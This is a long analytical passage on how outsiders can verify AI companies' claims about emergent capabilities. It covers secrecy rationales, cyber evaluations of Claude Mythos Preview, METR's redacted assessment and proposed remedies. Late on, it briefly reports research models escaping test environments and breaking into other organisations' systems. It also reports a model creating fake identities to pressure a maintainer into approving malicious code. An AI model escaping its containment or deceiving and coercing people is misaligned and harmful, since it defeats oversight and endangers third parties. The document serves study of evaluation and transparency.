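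Much of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report would not help an attacker. A fraudster who wants to write convincing emails gains nothing from knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has. The report also shows how a company can demonstrate a risky ability without publishing instructions for causing harm. A tester connected an early version of GPT-4 to chemistry tools and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a given compound. OpenAI warned that the same steps could work for dangerous compounds, but the example it printed used a leukaemia drug.

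Whether publishing details helps attackers more than defenders depends largely on how fast defenders can act. They can often fix an ordinary software bug within days, but replacing cryptography takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several years moving their systems to new cryptographic standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. In the meantime, most defenders need to know which systems to replace, but only attackers need the exact method for breaking them.

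Cryptographers are an exception. The companies say the new standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Outside specialists can't test this without knowing how the attacks work, so secrecy also makes defence harder.

The most doubtful premise is that secrecy will hold. Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories". Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, published it the day before the joint statement, after the US government had publicly referred to the findings. She supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves, but opposes slowing the research because adversaries could make the same discoveries.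 She also has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser to defend continuing their research, but her argument also gives them less reason to rely on secrecy. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, although they don't say whether they found the same ones. They also point out that not all laboratories are American. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which suggests that many more people could soon have similar tools. The delay may be longer, because the companies made these discoveries with models they had not released.

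Secrecy can therefore give defenders more time, but it helps only if they use that time. Suppose they need twelve months to replace a vulnerable system, and attackers could exploit a published method after one month. Publication would leave the system exposed for eleven months. If the method stays secret and attackers take eight months to discover it, the exposure falls to four months. But if secrecy makes defenders less urgent and they take twenty months, the system is exposed for twelve months, one month longer than with publication. The companies tried to avoid this by announcing that the weaknesses exist while keeping the methods private.

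### Not speeding up a race

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets out the argument about racing in detail. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work close to the frontier and the leader has a smaller lead. If making an advanced system safe takes six months after the rest of it works, a developer with a one-year lead can finish the safety work and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would have to let a possibly less careful rival overtake it.

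The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable. With more competitors, at least one is more likely to go ahead without precautions, and it is harder for all of them to agree to take precautions.

OpenAI made a similar argument in the GPT-4 report, which used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI said this was one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the risk. They expected that either waiting another six months or running a quieter publicity campaign would reduce it.

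Neither of those measures involves technical secrecy. OpenAI also found that GPT-4 was most likely to affect other countries by increasing demand for competing products, which a successful product can do even if its developer publishes nothing about how it works. A company that publicizes a new ability and then withholds the evidence to avoid a race has already given rivals a reason to hurry, though withholding the details can still make the ability harder to copy.

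The argument also assumes that the leader will use its lead for safety. If the leader never pauses or accepts a weaker but safer product, a longer lead benefits it commercially without making the technology safer.

Bostrom also gives several reasons in favour of openness. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will control advanced AI. It also lets outsiders correct a developer's excessive optimism. Bostrom thinks this optimism is a bigger problem for safety than for performance, because developers get more objective feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe.

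He also thought early openness might do little harm, because if advanced AI was still far off, anything published early would probably have spread by the time it mattered. That argument is weaker now that AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), cutting most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. It said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

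Bostrom judges the many dimensions of openness separately. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) had also asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom worries most about sharing scientific insights and source code. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. He thinks openness about abilities and expected progress has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but might also intensify a race. Checking a claim about emergence often requires only this last kind of information.

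### Protecting investment

Companies spend large sums on training models and want to earn the money back. Bostrom connects this to an economic tradition going back to Joseph Schumpeter. Once an idea exists, society gains most in the short run if everyone can use it for free, but a firm that can't profit from its ideas has less reason to look for new ones. Temporary monopolies therefore raise prices but may lead to better products later.

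Firms have reasons to innovate even without secrecy. Copying takes time, so the originator of an idea has a head start. A company can give away software and sell related services. Openness also helps firms recruit researchers, who like to publish, and it saves laboratories from repeating each other's work. Bostrom concluded that a general rule requiring more openness could either speed up or slow down progress, but he thought that a single laboratory choosing to share more of its basic research would probably speed it up. Leading models have become far more expensive to train since 2017, which strengthens the commercial case for secrecy.

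This justification applies to nearly everything a company might withhold, even if publishing it would pose no danger to the public. But it gives readers no reason to accept the company's claims. A drug company may keep its manufacturing process secret, but it still has to show regulators its trial results before it can sell the drug.

### Avoiding lawsuits over training data

Companies have a motive to say little about where their training data came from, because a detailed list of sources may give evidence to people who want to sue them. Authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books, and in June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

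A company may have no right to share the text it trained a model on. GPT-4's training data, for example, included material licensed from other companies, and web pages often contain copyrighted writing and personal information. That is a good reason not to hand out copies, but it doesn't prevent the company from describing the data or searching it on request.

The company may also want to avoid being caught, which is a reason to withhold even a description. This reason is unrelated to safety, and acting on it protects the company at the expense of people who may have a valid claim against it.

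### What each ground covers

Outsiders might ask for any of six things to verify a claim about emergence. The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each reason supports withholding them if the model is among the company's newest.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could check with it | Misuse | Race | Investment | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model can do, and how it does it | Strong if the model has dangerous abilities | Strong | Strong | Moderate, since models can reproduce training text |
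| Full training data | Where an ability came from | Weak, except for a few hazardous documents | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Data summary | Whether the training data included relevant material | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Checkpoints | When an ability appeared during training | Strong for late ones if the model is dangerous, weak for early ones | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Evaluation logs | Whether the model succeeds, and how reliably | Strong for dangerous tasks, otherwise weak | Weak | Weak, except for long reasoning traces | Weak |
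| Prior forecasts | Whether the developers expected the ability | Weak | Moderate before release, weak afterwards | Moderate before release, weak afterwards | Weak |

**Weights.** Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, and the company can't take it back. If a model can find flaws in cryptography that people rely on, the risk of misuse justifies keeping its weights completely secret. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of release for open-weight models, chosen by a rigorous risk assessment of each model.

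The secrecy of very old models would be hard to justify under such an assessment. Anyone can now download models far more capable than the original GPT-3, so releasing its weights would give attackers and rivals almost nothing. It would also let researchers repeat the studies that used it.

Outsiders can also check some claims without the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method by which a company commits to a model and proves that each response came from it. This would help with the versioning problem, because researchers could be sure they were all testing the same model. The proof would not show how the company had trained the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the method is still a prototype, with an overhead of 70 to 95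 times. For now, this makes it better suited to occasional tests than to everyday use.

The race, investment and legal grounds for withholding training data are much stronger than the misuse ground, because most of the text is not dangerous and attackers can already read the public part of it. By Bostrom's reasoning, sharing data would make a race closer, since data is one of the few advantages a developer keeps once everyone has the same algorithms.

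These reasons justify withholding the training text more than they justify withholding facts about it. Google's researchers counted the translated sentences in PaLM's training data and published the result without releasing the data. Similarly, OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the exam questions used in its report, scored the model again without the questions it found, and reported the lower of the two scores.

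Safety can hardly justify hiding what share of a model's training text is in Bengali or whether it includes chess games. Such facts were enough to refute one claim about PaLM and clarify another about GPT-4. Rivals might learn something from a very detailed breakdown, and a list of websites could attract lawsuits. A company could leave out both and still say whether the data included material related to an ability it says the model wasn't trained for. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

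A checkpoint from the end of training is almost the same as the finished model, so it carries the same risks. Early checkpoints are much less capable, but rivals could learn a good deal from a full series about how the company trains its models. The company could publish test scores from the checkpoints instead.

OpenAI gave multiple-choice exams to GPT-4 before and after training it with human feedback, and found that the two versions did equally well on average. It concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. Readers have to trust OpenAI's figures, but they can see what evidence it based this conclusion on.

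**Evaluation logs** contain the questions, the model's answers, the scoring and any failed attempts. Logs from tests of arithmetic, chess or stories about false beliefs contain nothing an attacker could use. OpenAI released software with GPT-4 that lets people run tests and examine the results question by question, so it evidently saw no general danger in such records.

Companies have one good reason outside the four grounds to keep test questions private, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models. They can deal with this by publishing a sample, or by waiting until they stop using the test. They also have reason to withhold long reasoning traces, which rivals can use for distillation. But most companies also keep the code and prompts for ordinary tests private, which the four grounds do not justify.

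A forecast of a model's abilities could show rivals what a company expects to achieve, so the company may have a reason to keep it private until the model is released. After release, that reason mostly disappears. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI called accurate forecasts of future abilities important for safety. It said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

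A company can prove that it made a forecast in advance without revealing it at the time. It writes the forecast in a file, adds some random text and runs the file through a *hash function*, which turns it into a short fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint before training and the file after release. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company has not changed the file. The random text prevents people from checking guesses about the forecast against the fingerprint. The company would also have to commit to all its forecasts together, or it could make several and reveal only the one that came true.

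### When the evidence is the danger

In cryptography, the best evidence for an ability can also be what makes it dangerous. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains how outsiders could check Anthropic's July attacks. The attack on HAWK takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can run it and see whether it recovers secret keys and forges signatures. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, so checking it often requires human experts, even with a computer-checked proof.

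Publishing the same evidence for the December findings would let anyone carry out the attacks, so the risk of misuse justifies withholding all of it for now. The companies could instead break a test key chosen by independent experts, which would show that an attack works without revealing how. Doing this publicly would still tell attackers which system to study.

Outsiders have some indirect evidence that the findings are real. Two competing companies reported them together, and both are spending money to replace their own systems years earlier than planned. The US National Security Agency has also urged a faster move to the new standards. Outsiders can therefore reasonably believe that the models found serious weaknesses. But they can tell little about whether the ability emerged in any of the senses discussed earlier, because they don't know which models succeeded, whether earlier models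 had tried and failed, or how much the researchers helped.

The secrecy about timing is harder to assess. An exact date could help an attacker estimate how capable a model has to be to find the weaknesses, so there may be a safety reason for withholding it. That reason will weaken as defenders replace the vulnerable systems. The methods could stay dangerous for longer, because attackers may have stored encrypted messages that they can't yet read. The companies say they are consulting the government about what to disclose and when, but they have not given a date for publishing the methods or the timelines.

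## What chosen outside testers can confirm

A company that considers its evidence too dangerous or too valuable to publish can still show it to a few outsiders. In *selected outside testing*, those outsiders evaluate a model on terms agreed with its developer. They may see models and records that the public never will, but everyone else has to rely on their judgement and on what the agreement lets them report.

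Anthropic took this route with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at breaking into software, so Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, who could use it to repair important systems before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's findings. Nicholas Carlini, who had tested OpenAI's chess-playing model as an outsider in 2023, was now writing about his own employer's model.

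The post makes three claims that need different evidence. The first, about the *level* of ability, is that a user can direct the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The second is that this is a *jump* from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never managed to write a working attack by itself. The third, about the *origin* of these skills, is that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have them, and that they "emerged as a downstream consequence" of its getting better at coding, reasoning and working on its own.

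### The level of ability

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an *exploit*, which turns the flaw into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws. Such findings are easier to verify than most claims about AI, because the software's maintainers can test whether a flaw is real. One flaw went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and has since been fixed.

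Most of the flaws were still secret, however, because maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them when the post appeared, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic offered partial substitutes for publishing the details. Security professionals it had hired reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic also published hash fingerprints of some of its unpublished findings and promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting the flaws to maintainers. A fingerprint can show that Anthropic already had a document in April, but not how much people helped the model. Carlini and colleagues say the model found almost all the flaws with no help after an opening instruction.

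They also gave some account of unsuccessful attempts, which announcements of this kind often leave out. The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000. They point out that the smaller figure means little, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes exercises in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model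 to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, it lacked some common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The results may also understate the model's ability, since its performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

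AISI's tests are better than an existence proof because they measured how often the model succeeded. They confirm that its ability was high. They did not cover the broader claim about every major operating system and browser, so readers still need evidence from the flaws themselves to check that claim.

### The size of the jump

The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's crash test, each model tried to crash programs from about 7,000 starting points, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from each starting point on a five-level severity scale.

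| Measure | Tester | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | Anthropic | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Crashes at the two lowest levels of severity | Anthropic | Roughly 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at the highest level of severity | Anthropic | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack | AISI | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
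| Simulated attacks completed | AISI | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview looks much larger when only complete success counts. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes and completed about a third more steps in AISI's simulation. But only Mythos Preview achieved any of the hardest outcomes, and it produced 181 exploits to Opus 4.6's 2. All-or-nothing scoring produced similar jumps in the arithmetic tests on GPT-3. The jump matters in practice because attackers care about finished attacks, but the largest jumps may exaggerate how much the underlying skill improved.

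Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index and plotted each model's score against time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

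That is good evidence of a real jump, but the size of the jump remains quite uncertain. Epoch AI also had to use results collected by others. Four sets of tests account for much of the improvement, including one from Anthropic and one from AISI, so the review is only partly independent of the evidence already described. The review also measures progress over time, not with model size. Outsiders can only guess how much computation Anthropic used to train Mythos Preview, so they can't tell whether the jump is an example of emergence with scale.

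Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traced part of this dispute to two versions with the same name. An early checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5 at security tasks, but the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the first benchmarks used were also too easy to show a difference between the April version and GPT-5.5.

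AISI did not say which version it tested, but it was probably the early one. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial network, in AISI's first tests, whereas Epoch AI reports that the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Even careful selected testers can therefore measure a different model from the one customers use.

The evidence was less clear on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even with an older tool. A fair comparison would give the older and newer models the same code and budget.

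There are also signs that older models were already good at finding security flaws. A start-up called AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

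### Where the skills came from

Neither AISI nor Epoch AI investigated the claim that the skills emerged from general improvements. Their evidence came from the model's performance, which is much the same whether a skill emerged unintentionally or from months of deliberate training.

Carlini and colleagues argue that if nobody knew about a flaw until the model found it, the model can't have reproduced it from its training data. This is a good argument against contamination, but the model may still have learned the skill from published descriptions of similar flaws.

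The claim also depends on what Anthropic means by "explicitly". It could mean that no training task rewarded the model for writing exploits. The pretraining data could still have been full of security research, and post-training could still have included related tasks such as repairing flaws. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. A model that practised repairing flaws could learn a lot about exploiting them, much as Marosi and Antal's chess models learned from related positions. If so, Anthropic's statement would be true, but many readers would take it to mean something stronger.

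If the early checkpoint was only about as good as GPT-5.5 and the April version was much better, the later part of training probably contributed a good deal to the skill. Only Anthropic knows whether that part was more of the same general training or included security exercises.

An outside tester could check Anthropic's account with a list of the post-training tasks and the security scores of successive checkpoints. If the tasks included no security work and the security scores rose along with the coding and reasoning scores, that would support the account. A sharp rise in security scores just after the company added security exercises would be strong evidence against it. The tester could report either result without publishing any security flaws.

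The checks also don't show whether Anthropic expected the jump. In March 2026, the company wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but this was a description of the older model rather than a forecast for the new one.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has seen internal records of this kind, though for a different question. Its access has varied widely. When METR (2026) evaluated a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests through an API over 10 working days. METR did the work unpaid and drafted the summary, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

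METR's assessment of November 2026 went much deeper, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

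METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that most of the team, but not all, held this view.

Readers can see part of the evidence. METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable choices of method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

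Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Including the models Anthropic had not released makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. METR plotted these models on the same timeline as the public ones, using the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders could not have drawn this graph, so they had less evidence on whether the jump in April was an isolated event.

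The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training computation faster than before. It estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active when METR's report appeared, suggests another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may just have benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

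This explanation fits the public scores. AI agents were still weak in 2024, and nobody credited AI assistance for that year's acceleration. But similar curves can have different causes, and METR was in a better position to judge the cause because it had seen Anthropic's internal measures of reinforcement learning.

### What readers take on trust

Readers can't weigh the two explanations in the same way. The agreement let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that had mattered most to METR. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to say when its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

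So readers know roughly where the redactions are, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about it. Another group might have reached a different conclusion from the same records.

Readers also have to trust that the records were accurate and complete. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

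Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, which rivals could use directly. Outsiders who haven't seen the redacted passages can't tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to.

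METR's access still gave the public information it could not have got from Anthropic's announcements. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up the company's research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from the company's figures that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

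In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have known how close Anthropic's private estimate was to two.

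### The findings that are hardest to verify

In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, August 2026), the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify, because companies keep most results about unreleased models to themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that some of their research models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but says that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

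If a company says nothing about an incident, outsiders may not know that there is anything to ask about. They at least know what to ask about when a company announces an ability, even if they can't check the claim.

The organisations the models broke into might have found traces in their own records, though they would have struggled to tell that an AI system was responsible. Selected testers are sometimes present when something goes wrong. Bot Mutiny reports that during one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

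An important finding isn't always hard to verify, either. Mythos Preview's ability to carry out a long simulated attack was important, and AISI measured it within days or weeks of the announcement. Holz's argument is strongest for events inside a company and for a model's training history, because testing the finished model may reveal neither.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that showing these records to a few trusted experts is not enough. She says that companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, so readers know roughly what the accountant's signature means. AI experts are still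 working out their rules, and other researchers need to see the evidence to correct mistakes in the method.

Cotra was writing about risk, but claims about emergence have the same difficulty. There is no agreed standard for how much security material a model's training can include before its skill no longer counts as emergent. If METR privately confirmed Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview, readers would need to know what METR had searched for and what it had decided to ignore.

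### Comparing the remedies

The table compares four ways to improve outside checks, assuming that a company keeps its weights and training data private.

| Remedy | Level of ability | Size of a jump | Origin of an ability | Can other people check the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with the right to publish | Yes | Yes, if they can test earlier models | Yes, if they can see training records | Only the parts that the company doesn't redact |
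| Legal protection for researchers | Yes, for released models | Only while older models are available | No | Yes, by repeating the tests |
| Secure remote access to weights or data | Yes | Yes, if it includes checkpoints | Partly, if it includes a search of the data | Yes, if they also get access |
| Public logs of forecasts | No | No, but they can show whether developers expected it | No | Yes |

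Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It also says that Anthropic has started to give METR "employee-like access". This access could narrow the gap between what METR and Anthropic know, but the public learns more only if METR can publish what it finds.

In a May 2026 review, METR used its freedom to criticise an earlier Anthropic risk report, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One reason was that the report relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. If Anthropic could have blocked the review, readers might never have learned of these faults.

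Evaluators can face pressures other than money. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Disclosure helps, but a company that chooses its evaluators can still decline to invite one back.

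A stronger agreement would let someone other than the company settle disputes about redactions. It could also set a date for publishing the redacted evidence, since commercial secrets lose value as models age. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful option, in which the US Congress would subpoena the full report.

The confusion over Mythos Preview is easier to prevent, because evaluators can state exactly which version they tested. The company could publish a fingerprint of each version's weights so that readers could check whether two reports cover the same model.

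Companies' terms of use can forbid some tests researchers want to run, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who tries. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a "safe harbour", in which companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. Its main advantage is that the company doesn't choose the testers. It would not have helped most researchers test Mythos Preview in April, because they could not use the model, and it would not give anyone access to training records. Companies would also need a way to distinguish researchers from attackers posing as researchers.

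**Remote access.** A researcher could send an experiment to the company's computers and receive only the results, so the weights would never leave the company. The National Deep Inference Fabric already offers something similar for open-weight models. Such a system would let outsiders repeat Anthropic's introspection experiments on Claude instead of on substitute models.

The same approach could work for training data. A researcher could ask how many documents or training tasks involve writing exploits and get back only the count. Barmina and colleagues' index of OLMo 3's data shows that exact searches on this scale are practical, despite their limits. The researcher would also have to trust that the company had included everything. Publishing a fingerprint of the dataset before the search would make it harder to remove files later. A company might reasonably limit the number of questions,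 because someone who asked enough of them could work out much of its training recipe.

**Forecast logs** would be the easiest remedy, and Anthropic already has most of what it needs. METR has seen the company's forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic has used fingerprints to commit itself to secret documents about software flaws. It could commit itself to its forecasts in the same way.

A log could have shown whether Anthropic expected Mythos Preview's gain in exploit writing. If the log had included a prediction of the gain, Anthropic could hardly have called it a surprise. If the log had covered coding and reasoning in detail but left out exploit writing, that would have been some evidence that the developers didn't expect the gain, though they might have forgotten to write it down.

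## Which hypotheses get tested

Remote access and forecast logs would help outsiders check claims that companies have made, but access also affects which hypotheses researchers test. Schaeffer and colleagues could experiment on GPT-3 but not on PaLM, so they had little chance of finding any cause of PaLM's jumps other than the scoring.

This kind of selection can distort a field even if every published study is sound. Suppose outsiders can support a claim about a closed model by prompting it, but can refute the claim only by searching the model's training data, which they cannot access. They will publish more and more results that support the claim and none that refute it, whether or not the claim is true.

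### Four kinds of hypothesis

Researchers can test some ideas about emergence by typing questions into a chatbot. Others require a model's weights, its training data and checkpoints, or large new training runs. The four examples below are speculative.

A chatbot that plays chess well may also play a new variant well after reading the rules once. Anyone with an account could test this by inventing a variant, such as one in which a knight turns into a bishop whenever it captures, and checking the chatbot's moves. Good play would show that the chatbot's skill extends beyond ordinary chess, though it might have written and run a program to choose the moves.

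Researchers who have a large general-purpose model's weights could test whether it keeps an internal map of the chessboard, as Karvonen's small chess model does, and uses that map to choose moves. A university group with a few powerful graphics processors could run this test on an open-weight model by erasing a piece from the map and checking whether the model's moves change. Only staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, or people those companies give access to the weights, could run it on GPT or Claude.

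Training data and checkpoints let researchers study how one ability leads to another. For example, a model might start to solve false-belief stories soon after it learns to track who is present in a scene. Anyone who can run the Allen Institute's OLMo models could test both skills at successive checkpoints and search the training data for similar stories. Outsiders can't do this with a leading commercial model.

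The most expensive hypotheses to test concern what a large model would have learned from different data. One hypothesis is that a model trained on ordinary programming, but on nothing about computer security, would still learn to write exploits once it programmed well enough. This is a stronger version of what Anthropic claims about Mythos Preview. Testing it would require training a model of roughly Mythos Preview's ability on filtered data. Only a few companies could afford this, and they have little commercial reason to build a deliberately worse model. Academics could run the experiment on small models, but they would learn nothing if those models couldn't write exploits even after training on security texts.

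### What researchers do with open weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of CSET examined how this difference in access affects published work. They chose eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, and searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. For each family, they read up to 100 of the most cited papers to see how the model had been used. After they excluded papers that only mentioned a model or only prompted it, 258 of about 550 remained, all of which had needed the weights. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found 137 that had used one.

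They sorted the uses into eight categories. One is prompting, which works with any model. The table shows the other seven.

| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a task or subject | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examination | Study its parameters and internal activity | 27% | To a very limited extent |
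| Compression | Shrink it so that it runs on cheaper hardware | 27% | No |
| Modification | Change its design or edit parts of it | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | Train it on a large amount of new general text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge it with another model, such as one that processes images | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how well it runs on different machines | 1% | No |

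Many papers did more than one of these things. The percentages don't show how common each use is among all papers on open models, because Miller and colleagues had excluded papers that only prompted a model. The comparison with closed models is more informative. All 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted those models, and none fine-tuned them. The other eight closed-model papers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, and Miller and colleagues found them only by looking specifically for fine-tuning.

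Some of the research that needed access to model weights is directly relevant to emergence. Several groups examined a model's internal activity to see how it learns a new task from examples in the prompt, or how its layers build a prediction.

A limited fine-tuning service can still be enough for a good experiment. Researchers studying the "reversal curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 and an early Llama model on invented facts of the form "A is B". Neither model could reliably work out that B is A. Because the researchers had made up the facts, they knew the models had never seen the reversed versions. They needed only 3,600 examples, well within OpenAI's limit.

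But such services can change at any time. While Miller and colleagues were doing their study, OpenAI cut the amount of data a user could upload for fine-tuning from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes.

None of the eight model families in the study by Miller and colleagues came with its pretraining data, so the papers could show what researchers learn from weights but very little about what they could learn from data and checkpoints. Miller and colleagues chose popular models that did well on benchmarks, and acknowledge that this left out models such as OLMo.

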